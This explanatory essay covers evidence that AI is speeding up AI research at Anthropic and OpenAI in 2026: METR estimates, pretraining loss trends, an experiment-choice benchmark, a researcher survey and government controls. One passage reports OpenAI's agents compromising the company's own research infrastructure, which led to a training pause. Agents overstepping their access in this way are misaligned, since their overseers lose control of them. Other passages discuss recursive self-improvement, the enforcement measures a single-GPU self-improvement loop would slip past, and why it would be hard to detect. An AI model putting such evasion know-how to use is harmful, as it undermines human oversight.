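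In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

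METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them much more than that. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. In a July 2026 discussion of how to measure AI's research ability, METR advised a great deal of caution about studies based on self-reports. Still, individuals could really gain a lot while the company gains only a little if some of the work has to wait for experiments or reviewers, as Amdahl's law shows.

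The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the doubling may instead have come from training models to reason at large scale, which Anthropic was perhaps late to benefit from. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The data are sparse, but nostalgebraist reads them as showing one sudden increase in pace at each company, followed by roughly steady progress rather than continuing acceleration.

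METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this judgement properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

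OpenAI's results are less dramatic. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, although the two figures use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. Evidently, the work that agents do can increase enormously while progress speeds up only modestly.

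### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) also gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on unseen text from the company's own code, a measure that depends less on the choice of test questions. From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

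The figure of seven is partly a result of how little progress came before, so it does not necessarily mean that progress is now fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training. Steady improvement in pretraining resumed with GPT-5.3.

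The measurement is also in doubt. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may have distorted the earlier part of the record.

A larger model, better data or a new training method could each lower the loss, with or without help from AI agents, so even a perfect measurement of the fall would not show what caused it. The record is good evidence that something in OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but only weak evidence that AI systems were responsible.

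### Choosing experiments well

If experiments limit research, an AI that chooses them well could make up for some of the disadvantage of having fewer chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so better coding could not explain a better result.

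Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt that any of 24 recruited experts made on each task. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. On tasks like these, a programmer with eight chips and the model's advice could therefore learn about as much as one of those experts could with 18 chips.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would increase 16-fold in a year, which would greatly help someone with few chips. But a laboratory can use the same advice on all its chips, and would probably have a better model before the public did. Eight tasks are also a small sample, and a model that is good at answering a given research question may still be poor at choosing which questions to ask.

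### Why faster research is not yet an explosion

METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, whereas an intelligence explosion would produce years of progress in months or less. Anthropic employees told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant and seldom contributed on its own.

The faster pace would be an explosion only if it led to a still faster one. At a steady two years of progress per year, ten years' worth takes five years. If every year's worth of progress doubled the pace again, like the ever-shorter rounds in Ord's example, all ten would take less than a year. Twelve months of noisy scores is too little data to tell which is happening.

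METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, data and compute, but changed its mind several times as it learned more and was not confident in the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a short trend and assumes that the remaining parts of research will be no harder to automate.

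Anthropic's rules include an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed this threshold, but agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also urged companies to slow down and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Either company could benefit from appearing both powerful and responsible, but the concern is at least consistent with the measurements the two companies have published.

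### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. They had invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept.

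Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but in 16 of the interviews researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. They raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

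The researchers at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. If the academics are right, an outsider has a better chance of supplying the decisive idea. Each group has a reason to favour its own view. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the laboratories, which need to impress investors, while academics told Field and colleagues that discussing an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations.

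Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. Field and colleagues put the number at 17 of 25 in their summary, but in their results section they report that half of the 20 who gave clear answers expected this and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason was that selling such a system would help competitors. Participants also said that chips serving customers can't run research at the same time. One thought that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

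Others thought that laboratories would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors. One start-up founder said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to show growing revenue. Events since then fit both views. Companies have kept selling strong models, but METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased ones between July and October 2026. A programmer who rents the best public model may already be using an older generation than Anthropic's staff use.

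### What the US government did in 2026

A government can also decide who gets to use a model. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

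The withdrawal lasted 19 days and showed how quickly a government can take a large company's best products off the market. But a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it for research, and chips that no longer serve customers become available for experiments. To stop an intelligence explosion, a rule about releases would also have to cover the use of AI to improve AI inside the laboratory.

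States can also speed up that loop. The Manhattan Project shows how far money and priority access to materials can bring a technology forward. Laboratories that already have tens of billions of dollars may benefit more from fast permits for data centres and power stations, or from a government order giving them priority for chips, than from extra money. If several laboratories had similar methods, such help could decide which finished first.

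Governments often steer AI laboratories by setting conditions. Officials with early access to a model can ask for changes before it goes on sale, and a government that is a large customer can choose which abilities to pay for. The American government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements of this kind. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to regulate themselves on safety, and the June export controls were a sharp exception.

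An outright stop is easy to order, because a frontier laboratory has named directors and data centres that need a great deal of electricity, but it is harder to make the order effective. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. In August, it imposed further limits on Astra. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but researchers assigned more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. If a government restricted one dangerous model, a laboratory could likewise use the same chips to improve another.

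Stopping one laboratory also leaves its competitors running. Anthropic says that it would probably slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. If a government halted the laboratories in its own country, a foreign laboratory could take the lead.

### How far the state can reach a lone programmer

Someone working alone with a single GPU would be much harder to find, because they would have no data centre to inspect and no employees who might alert the authorities. A rule that applies only from 10^25 operations, as Anthropic recommends, would not cover a method that works with a millionth as many. Officials can delay a release only if somebody plans one, and they can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

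One laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that checking whether even large companies complied with limits on self-improvement would be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. These objections are much stronger against searching millions of private computers for one unusual program.

A programmer who relies on rented services is easier for a government to monitor and stop. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and laboratories can see the requests customers send to their models. A government could order both to report suspicious work or cut off an account. These measures would miss someone who runs an open-weight model at home, but by the earlier memory estimates, the best of those models need far more hardware than a single gaming card.

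Once officials have identified the programmer, they can easily stop the work. The police can seize one computer without cutting off millions of customers or alarming investors, and the programmer has no legal department to delay them. The state's main difficulty is noticing in time. It would have a better chance if the method needed more chips after its first success, because the programmer would have to rent them or find a partner. If the whole self-improvement loop fits on hardware the programmer already owns, the first visible sign may be what the finished system does.
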